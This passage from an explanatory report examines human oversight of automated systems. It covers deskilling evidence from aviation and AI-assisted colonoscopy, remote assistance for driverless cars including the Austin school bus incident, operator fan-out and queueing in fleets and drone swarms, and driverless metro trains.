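However, the experiment does not prove that automation caused the weakness. Casner's team did not test the same pilots before their years in automated cockpits, so the mental tasks may have been harder all along. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also did worse on these tasks. Wandering attention may have eroded their skills, or less able pilots may daydream more. If wandering attention does erode skill, two pilots with the same hours on autopilot could retain very different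 amounts of skill, depending on whether they followed the flight in their heads.

There is also some disagreement about whether automation erodes manual skills. A team of endoscopists, defending their own study of lost skills, cited a 2016 aviation experiment as evidence that heavy use of automation reduces manual flying ability. The experiment's sixteen pilots are too few to settle the question. The Air France 447 crash does not settle it either, because nobody had taught the co-pilots the relevant skill, so they could not have lost it.

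### Endoscopists without their software

The endoscopists' study has become the most prominent evidence that AI can erode professional skill. It concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

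*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. The software then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations after the introduction at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

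| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means the doctors found an adenoma in about one fewer patient out of every 17. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

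This observational study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the result. The most obvious candidate is workload. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and their examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors in a hurry may search less carefully. The researchers could not check whether doctors had rushed, because they had no data on how long each one took to withdraw the camera, which is when most of the searching happens.

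The third row of the table is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of deskilling. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. It could mean that AI only partly made up for lost skill, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

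The differences between centres and doctors raise further doubts. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually good three months is often followed by a worse period just by chance, which is known as regression to the mean. The rate also fell by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists but only 2.9 among the 14 men. The software doesn't obviously explain this gap, and with so few doctors, a few individuals can change the overall result.

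Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become complacent rather than deskilled. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI to draw a box on the screen may search less actively without it. If so, a reminder or a change in routine might quickly reverse the fall.

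van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, proposed that doctors shift their effort to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, when software reliably does the spotting. They regard this as harmless unless the software is missing or wrong. In the reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now establish whether the effect is genuine.

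Okumura and colleagues found no such effect at a single centre, where they followed endoscopists for three years using more than 4,700 matched examinations. According to an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved when working without AI, while the others stayed about the same. The study is valuable evidence on skill because it lasted much longer than the Polish one, but the team included developers of the software. The editorial also tries to reconcile the two studies by saying that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong because all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

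The Polish result justifies running a proper trial, but the evidence is too weak to estimate reliably how much skill doctors will lose.

### What practice restores

Drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first, which is the clearest measured benefit of practice. Zhang's team thought that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new kinds of alert. But the second takeover usually came in the same session or soon afterwards, when participants knew what to expect. Drivers who could anticipate a request took over about half a second faster even without practice, so some of the one-second gain may disappear after months without a request.

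Airlines rely on simulators, which can reproduce emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended more training in manual flying at high altitude and in recovering from stalls. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train their pilots in full-stall recovery. It is hard to measure how many accidents this training has prevented, because airliners very rarely stalled even before the requirement.

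If hand-flying survives neglect reasonably well, as Casner's results suggest, then pilots who spend an hour of refresher training steering by hand while the computer still shows the route are practising the more durable skill. They would probably gain more from switching off the map and working out their position, or from diagnosing a failed instrument without advance warning, as the Air France crew needed to do.

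For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommended scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The records are a good idea, but the practice is less certain to work. In the months after the Polish centres introduced the software, doctors there did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and their unaided detection rate was still lower than before. If the drop was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

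## Remote help for driverless cars and trucks

Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people in offices, sometimes on another continent, to help stopped vehicles get moving again. A taxi may carry only passengers, who have no duty to drive, and a truck may carry nobody, so there may be no driver on board to take back control. Under the road standard, a Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe stop without help, but a stopped taxi may be blocking a lane and still has a passenger to deliver.

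The most detailed public account of this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026, he wrote to seven companies to ask about their remote staff. His office published their replies together. The first is Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026), from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks.

### Monitoring, assistance and remote driving

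Remote monitoring means following a vehicle's position, faults and passengers from a distance without affecting how it drives. Remote assistance means giving information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. Remote driving means steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from a distance, usually with live video.

A remote driver has the same duty as the driver of a car with no automation, and the car may hit something if they look away. A remote assistant who looks away should only cause a delay, because the car is still driving itself or has stopped. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told the senator that its staff combine two roles, monitoring the fleet and advising vehicles that request help. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, said that its assistants do not watch vehicles between requests.

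Remote assistants who respond to requests from vehicles don't have to wait for a rare fault, which avoids much of the vigilance problem. But this arrangement works only if the software detects that it needs help. The Uber car in Tempe sounded its alert far too late for a remote assistant to have helped.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a hotel where a van is blocking the lane and someone has put out unfamiliar signs. Going by the procedures that Motional and Waymo described, the request runs roughly like this:

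1. The software recognises that it cannot resolve the situation with confidence, and the car stops or slows down.
2. The car sends images from its outside cameras, along with a question or a proposed plan.
3. A computer assigns the request to a free assistant. At Waymo, the assistant must hold a certificate for that type of request.
4. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. They might approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around the van.
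5. The driving system compares the answer with what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows it, delays it or rejects it.
6. If remote help does not solve the problem, the car stays where it is and the company sends someone to it.

Waymo says the average time between a car's request for help and the answer is "a matter of seconds". It also says that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant replies. In one example Waymo published, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to cross that path.

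Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, but others matter a great deal. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, lets its assistants approve manoeuvres that may take a vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. The assistant is in the loop for those decisions, but the driving system can still reject the manoeuvres.

A remote assistant also has to understand the scene with almost no context. The plant operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for the process, but a remote assistant sees a street for the first time, answers within seconds and moves on to a different car, perhaps in a different city.

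### What the companies told the senator

The table combines the letters with later answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The delays are for one-way transmission and exclude the time an assistant needs to think.

| Company | Remote driving | One-way delay | Where assistants work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania | US |
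| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Michigan | US |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | Nevada | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms | United States | US |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas, California | US, held for at least three years |
| Waymo | No | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | US or Philippine |
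| Zoox | No | Worst case 333 ms | United States | US |

Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely only after everything else has failed. One passage of the letter describing this policy says they can take control when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, but another says it must be stationary. Remote driving is meant to let staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to reach it.

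Waymo says in its letter that it has never used remote driving, but it also describes a tool that comes close. If a car stops next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

The companies mainly argue that an assistant's mistake or absence should not cause a crash, because the driving system remains responsible for avoiding collisions. Aurora adds that its trucks have no remote controls for an attacker to hijack. Waymo also cites a 2025 independent audit, which found that its practices followed guidance on remote assistance. The audit is somewhat reassuring, but an industry consortium wrote the guidance.

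About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, and Markey's office particularly objects to this. It argues that they may not know American road rules, that foreign laws may protect data less well, and that distance adds delay. Waymo replies that it trains them in local road rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States. The objection about road rules is reasonable, but a driving licence only roughly measures whether someone can interpret a particular scene on a screen. Testing assistants on recorded events, which Waymo says it does, more closely resembles the work.

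Working conditions also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both firms restrict personal phones. No company published error rates, so there is no way to tell whether the shorter shifts produce better answers.

### How often the vehicles need help

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that the figures would be misleading because companies measure them differently. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the number of requests reveals little about how well its cars drive, since most requests resolve themselves.

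Waymo is right that raw numbers can mislead, since a car that requests help whenever it is slightly uncertain may be safer than one that rarely does. But the senator had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. The companies withheld that figure too, although it would exclude requests that resolved on their own.

Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its software got better at driving around obstacles, but the total number of interactions may not have fallen, because other kinds of request may have become more common.

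Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on the remote help each ride can receive. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time and more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride even without pauses. This makes the most serious suspicion about the industry, that people are secretly driving the cars, implausible. It would still leave time for several short requests on every ride.

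### What a delay of 300 milliseconds does

Latency is the time information takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous. During that time, a car travels a distance of speed × delay. At 10 mph, which is about 4.5 metres per second, this gives

4.5 × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 metres

and the distance grows in proportion to speed:

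| Speed | Distance covered in 300 ms |
|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.3 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m |
| 130 km/h | 10.8 m |

A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and the driver's commands take more time to reach it. With Motional's delays of 300 and 80 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel 5.3 metres in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. Motional does not drive its cars remotely, but its figures give an idea of the delays on a real connection.

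Video delay also makes steering harder. A remote driver who sees the car drifting left turns the wheel to the right, but the picture does not change at once. If they turn further, the car will have swung too far to the right by the time they see the result. The novice plant operators Bainbridge described overshot their targets in much the same way.

A car that has stopped to wait for advice does not move during a 300-millisecond network delay, and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers only 0.4 metres. If the remote assistant takes five seconds to answer, the pedestrian covers 7 metres. The advice therefore goes out of date mainly because of the assistant's response time, so the car has to check its surroundings again before it moves, even with a fast connection.

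Waymo's messages take two-thirds longer to reach the Philippines than its American centres, as Markey's office correctly notes, but this adds a tenth of a second to an exchange that lasts several seconds. The office concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. Its criticism applies best to Tesla, the one company that permits remote driving in service, which did not disclose its latency. Tesla limits the danger by capping remote driving at 10 mph, and it says its system verifies the connection before accepting commands.

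### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other vehicles to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to describe what happened next.

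An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then drove past while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

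The car's software had correctly kept it waiting, but the human check led it to stop waiting and break the law.

All seven companies had assured the senator that their systems would not act on dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, although the car may have worked as designed. A driving system can reject a suggested path when its sensors detect a cyclist there. When it asks for help with a question it could not settle itself, it has much less basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard is therefore more convincing as protection against collisions than against misread signals.

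A human check can do more harm than good if the machine is usually right to be cautious. Suppose, for illustration, that cars stop for 1,000 school buses and each asks a remote assistant whether the bus's signals are on. In 990 cases they are, and in the other ten the car has stopped unnecessarily. An assistant who is wrong 1% of the time will send about ten cars past buses that are loading children, and will spare about ten others a needless wait. Wrongly sending a car ahead can endanger a child, while wrongly keeping it stopped causes a short delay, so a safer design would let one assistant keep a car stopped but require a second opinion, or clear evidence that the stop arms had folded, before letting it go.

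Investigators have not explained why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the assistant held an American licence and whether latency was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely. The assistant worked in Michigan rather than the Philippines, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should also have shown them out. The assistant may instead have seen poor images or answered in haste. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers.

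The NTSB still labelled its account preliminary in September 2026. CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027 (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The agency has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

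On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began examining whether a Waymo software update had fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update in November 2025. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents. It is not yet clear how many involved a remote assistant, so the mistake on East Oltorf Street may be typical or rare.

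Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The company also maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin. That total doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer, because human drivers pass school buses far more often. The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were on the road, but Waymo refused.

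### When stopping is unsafe

The companies' safety case relies heavily on the minimal risk condition. If the connection fails or nobody answers, the vehicle pulls over or stops. This works well on a quiet street with a free kerb, but badly where a stopped vehicle is a hazard or an obstruction, such as on a railway crossing, in a motorway lane or in front of a fire station.

After a mass shooting in Austin in early 2026, a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car out of the way. The remote staff had not moved it. Waymo's cars had also blocked traffic during a power cut in San Francisco the previous December, as Lung and Carlson (2026) note in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

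A car may also be right to stop but need to move a few minutes later. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in the traffic lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car, which had not pulled over by itself, to the kerb.

Markey's office points out that the companies' assurances depend on a vehicle being able to get off the road without advice. Waymo's creeping tool suggests that the company also foresees cases in which a car stops partly in a lane. Such cases are the best argument for allowing some remote driving. At walking pace, a delay of 300 milliseconds matters little, and moving a car a few metres may be far safer than leaving it in traffic. But attackers could exploit remote controls, and the controls are useless if the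 mobile network has failed. A company that rules out remote driving needs staff who can reach a stranded vehicle quickly, or a simple way for the police to move it.

### Rules for remote operation

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Senator Markey's office. NHTSA has imposed some conditions on individual companies. Zoox, whose robotaxi needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards, told Markey that the exemption expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting.

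California has gone further with rules released on 28 April 2026, which distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, as FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* explains. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* lists requirements for licences, permits and training. Companies must also answer emergency workers over a two-way link within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. Some of these provisions took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in the rest.

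These limits address the blocked ambulance more directly than a latency limit would. But answering a police officer within 30 seconds does not guarantee that the car will move, and two minutes is a long time for an ambulance to wait. The rules also require that emergency workers have access to manual override systems, so they can move a vehicle when remote help fails.

California's rules also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks. Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed, according to Popa (2026) in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. Companies must first test with a safety driver on board, so the trucks will not depend on remote help at first.

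Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for driving. Their duties include detecting and responding to problems during a journey. In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026, before fully implementing the Act in the second half of 2027.

Germany has instead written rules specifically for remote driving. A regulation in force since 1 December 2025 permits it on public roads for a five-year trial and creates a single national framework for approvals, according to the law firm CMS in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* describes plans for a Berlin car-sharing service to deliver remotely driven cars to customers' doors. Such a car needs no automated driving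 system, because a person in a control centre does all the driving. That person has to watch the road continuously and cannot help another car at the same time.

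## One operator for many machines

A remote assistant, unlike a remote driver, can help many cars in turn. How many depends on how long the cars can go without help and how long each request takes to answer.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at once without their performance falling below a set standard. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derived it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

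Suppose a drone searches farmland for six minutes and then needs two minutes of new instructions. It occupies the operator for two minutes out of every eight, or a quarter of the time, so four such drones would keep the operator fully busy. In general, each machine takes up a share IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

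Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) explain the last form, NT/IT + 1, in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. NT/IT is the number of other machines the operator can attend to while the first works alone, and the 1 is the first machine. For the drones, this gives 6/2 + 1 = 4. In remote driving, neglect time is close to zero, so fan-out is close to one.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer even though it gets less done. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may work alone for hours, but writing them may take more time than the robot saves.

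The formula also assumes that the machines are identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each machine's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. One drone that needs attention every minute can make a team unmanageable, even if the team's average neglect time seems long enough.

### What waiting does to fan-out

Fan-out is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the operator turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that machines spend waiting, WT:

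fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each search drone waits one minute, fan-out drops from 4 to 3 (6/3 + 1). If each waits four minutes, it drops to 2.

A machine that needs help may wait because the operator is busy with another machine or has not noticed the need. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, in two half-hour sessions that required 7 or 13 changes of plan. Delays averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help. In the unnoticed cases, the operator typically forgot to order a drone to fire and left it circling, or let one fly into a danger area.

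Including these delays lowered the estimated fan-out by between 36% and 67%. The drop was 36% even for operators whose drones armed and fired automatically unless they vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another group had software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. They spent so long perfecting the schedule that they lost track of their four drones and could not control them effectively.

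Only three people used each type of software, so the experiment is weak evidence about which type is best. It is more convincing evidence that operators lost most time to problems they had not noticed, because this held across all the groups.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies another reason why the formula can give too high a number. Neglect time does not distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. If a nervous operator checks each search drone after two minutes instead of six, fan-out falls to 2/2 + 1 = 2, although the drones are no less capable.

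An operator who handles the full fan-out also has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator in the example should have two search drones, since three would take up 75% of the time. *Modelling Human Attributes in Autonomous Systems Operations* (Wang and Kosowski, 2019), a review for Australia's defence department, describes performance as highest at moderate workload and lower when operators have too much or too little to do. It also notes that this measure of busy time leaves out monitoring, so an operator who watches a screen all day can count as idle.

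### Requests as a queue

Robotaxi assistants usually have no fixed set of cars. Requests go to whoever is free, so it makes more sense to assess whether the whole team can keep up than whether each assistant can.

In an invented example, 2,000 cars each send a request every 30 minutes, answers take an average of one minute, and 70 assistants are on duty. About 66.7 requests arrive each minute (2,000 / 30), and the assistants can answer 70. If requests arrive at random and the answers vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only about ten seconds, but the assistants are busy 95% of the time. Keeping them busy less than 70% of the time would take 96 people.

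If demand doubles, so that each moving car sends a request every 15 minutes, about 133 requests arrive each minute. The assistants still answer 70, so the backlog at first grows by about 63 a minute. At that rate, 1,900 of the 2,000 cars would be waiting after half an hour.

The real number would be lower, because a car that is already waiting does not send another request. If B cars are waiting, only 2,000 − B can send new ones, so the backlog grows each minute by

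(2,000 − B) / 15 − 70 ≈ 63.3 − B/15

Ignoring the minute that each answer takes, this gives:

| Minutes after demand doubles | Cars waiting | Growth per minute | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63 | None |
| 5 | 270 | 45 | 4 min |
| 15 | 600 | 23 | 9 min |
| 30 | 820 | 9 | 12 min |
| 60 | 930 | 1 | 13 min |

The backlog levels off only once 950 cars, nearly half the fleet, have stopped. If demand then returned to normal, the assistants would still need about 70 minutes to clear the backlog, because they had so little spare capacity to begin with.

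The example is optimistic because it leaves out the effect a waiting car can have on the others. A car stopped in a traffic lane may block several more and cause them to send requests of their own.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they occasionally send a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

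As the power cut went on and the city urged residents to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the jams were blocking others. The order in which assistants answer requests then matters, because if one car is holding up ten behind it, answering the ten first won't get them moving. Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than the shortage of assistants alone would have. He had seen such weaknesses elsewhere in the industry, but had no inside information about Waymo's system.

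Smith also questioned whether such a car should be classified as Level 4. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label if the car pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way that a human driver would not. His challenge is fair, because a car waiting in a live lane has not reached a safe state.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was much smaller. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on emergency planning, and keep updating its training for emergency workers.

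The software update mainly reduces the number of requests, which makes more sense than hiring enough assistants for the worst day of the year. In the invented example, meeting the doubled demand would take 134 people, about half of whom would be idle on a normal day. The update also suits this backlog because thousands of cars faced the same problem, and one reliable report that the power is out can give all of them much of the information they need. The drawback is that a person checks fewer crossings at junctions where human drivers may also be confused. The update will not help much if the next surge comes from a flood or an earthquake.

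Waymo's account gives no figures for the number of requests, the length of the waits or the number of cars that got stuck. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how close the service is to its limit on an ordinary day.

### Forty-three cars per assistant

In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. The assistants only answer requests and do not each watch 43 cars, so this ratio is not a fan-out of 43.

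The ratio of cars to assistants is a poor measure of workload, which also depends on how often cars request help and how long each answer takes. With 43 cars per assistant and one-minute answers, a request from each car every two hours would keep each assistant busy 36% of the time. At the same ratio, a request from each car every half hour would give each assistant 43 minutes of work every 30 minutes, which is impossible.

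It is also unclear how many of the 3,000 vehicles are on the road at a given moment. The 70 assistants include a team that handles crashes and coordinates with emergency workers, and such a case could take much longer than a question about a blocked lane. Waymo could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its request rate and average handling time.

### A swarm of a hundred robots

The best field evidence on one person supervising a very large group of robots comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In November 2021, a team led by the contractor Raytheon BBN sent a swarm of small drones and ground robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, to search buildings for tags representing intelligence, enemies and explosives. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the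 workload of the "swarm commander" and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. The commander could order, for example, a search of the outside of a particular building. The software then chose suitable robots nearby, which planned their own routes and could automatically swap places when a battery ran low. A plan prepared in advance could also launch many such orders in stages. On one day, eight orders launched the opening wave of a swarm of 91 robots. Oregon State University reported that Adams compared the commander to a quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. In Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*, Raytheon BBN's Shane Clark likewise said that the operator dealt with the robots as a collective rather than as individuals.

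One person could direct so many robots because a swarm commander mostly deals with a handful of groups. Fan-out is the number of independent machines that each need separate attention, like the four drones that operators struggled with in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Adams and colleagues collected data over 12 shifts. On the main days, the swarm had between 81 and 93 real robots, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked almost the same to the commander. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

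Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) showed overload, concentrated in the hardest periods. On the day that important visitors came to watch, the commander was overloaded in 16% of the estimates during the first 35 minutes and in under 5% after that. The commander would normally let robots that were blocking each other clear the blockage on their own, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving and so issued more orders.

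The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, on a day of strong winds and repeated network failures. The commander was trying to get orders through to just 30 simulated robots at the time. Another overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, while the commander worked out which robots were still active and which drones needed new batteries. Equipment trouble and uncertainty about the state of the swarm seem to have contributed more to these overloads than the swarm's size.

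The 3.1% figure is less precise than it looks. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, even though they expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander. The noise meter also failed repeatedly. Because of these gaps, the estimate could have missed some overload. But stress raises heart rate and breathing, which probably made the physical part of the estimate too high at times.

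There were only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might do much worse. Other people swapped batteries, monitored safety and managed the link between the commander's orders and the robots, so the commander did not run the whole operation alone. Sometimes a team leader told the commander which orders to give.

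One commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose the robots. In shifts that mixed real and simulated drones, the software would assign either kind, so while people were working among the real drones, he had to pick out simulated ones by hand to avoid injuring someone. Selecting robots one at a time removes most of the advantage of commanding them in groups.

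Groups of military drones used outside such exercises are much smaller. Ukrainian units have used software from the company Swarmer that lets drones coordinate an attack among themselves, but the missions described publicly in 2025 typically involved about three drones. Adams and colleagues assumed a fast, reliable data link near the battlefield, which is hard to count on in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals.

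Fighter pilots have also begun to direct uncrewed aircraft. In a test over Nevada in October 2025, the pilot of an F-22 used a tablet in the cockpit to command a single MQ-20 drone. The fan-out formula assumes that the operator has nothing else to do, but a fighter pilot must also fly their own aircraft. If a drone needs 12 seconds of attention every minute, a full-time operator could in theory handle five, while a pilot who can spare only a fifth of their attention could handle one.

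## Smaller and remote crews for trains, ships and aircraft

One person can look after several machines only if the machines don't each need someone aboard. Besides steering, the crews of trains, ships and airliners have traditionally closed doors, fought fires, calmed passengers, noticed odd noises and checked each other's decisions. When a crew shrinks or leaves, each of these duties passes to a machine or to someone elsewhere, or nobody does it.

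### Metro trains with and without a driver

Trains on London's Victoria line have controlled their own speed since it opened in 1968, but a driver in the cab starts each one by pressing two buttons. Copenhagen's metro, which opened in 2002, needs nobody aboard, although stewards travel around the network. The driver's duties on a line like London's go elsewhere on a line like Copenhagen's:

| Duty | Driver in the cab | No staff aboard |
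|---|---|---|
| Doors | Driver checks the platform and closes them | Train closes them; sensors detect trapped objects |
| People on the track | Driver watches and brakes | Platform doors keep people out, or sensors stop the train |
| Breakdown | Driver tries to fix the fault or move the train | Control room tries a remote restart, then sends someone |
| Evacuation | Driver informs passengers and leads them out | Control room speaks to passengers and sends staff |

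Platform doors are the simplest way to prevent track intrusion, because they keep people off the track and trains do not have to detect them. Nuremberg's unattended lines instead have open platforms and use sensors that stop trains when they detect someone on the track, though a false alarm can also halt the service.

On an unattended line, the control room's work changes most during a breakdown, when controllers have to reassure passengers on several stranded trains at once while colleagues travel to each train. In July 2014, two breakdowns within a week stranded trains on Vancouver's unattended SkyTrain. Some passengers forced the doors open and walked along the elevated track, so trains could not safely restart until staff had cleared it. Although a driver could not have repaired the system, one on each train could have told passengers in person to stay on board.

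Removing the driver can also remove the person who would notice a train moving the wrong way and stop it. In Yokohama in June 2019, a broken wire kept a command to change direction from reaching the motors of an unattended train. The train left a terminus the wrong way and hit the buffers about 25 metres behind it, injuring more than a dozen people. If it gained speed at 1 metre per second squared and could brake at the same rate, a driver would have had about five seconds to notice the error and start braking. That is a short time, but a train leaving backwards is easy to notice.

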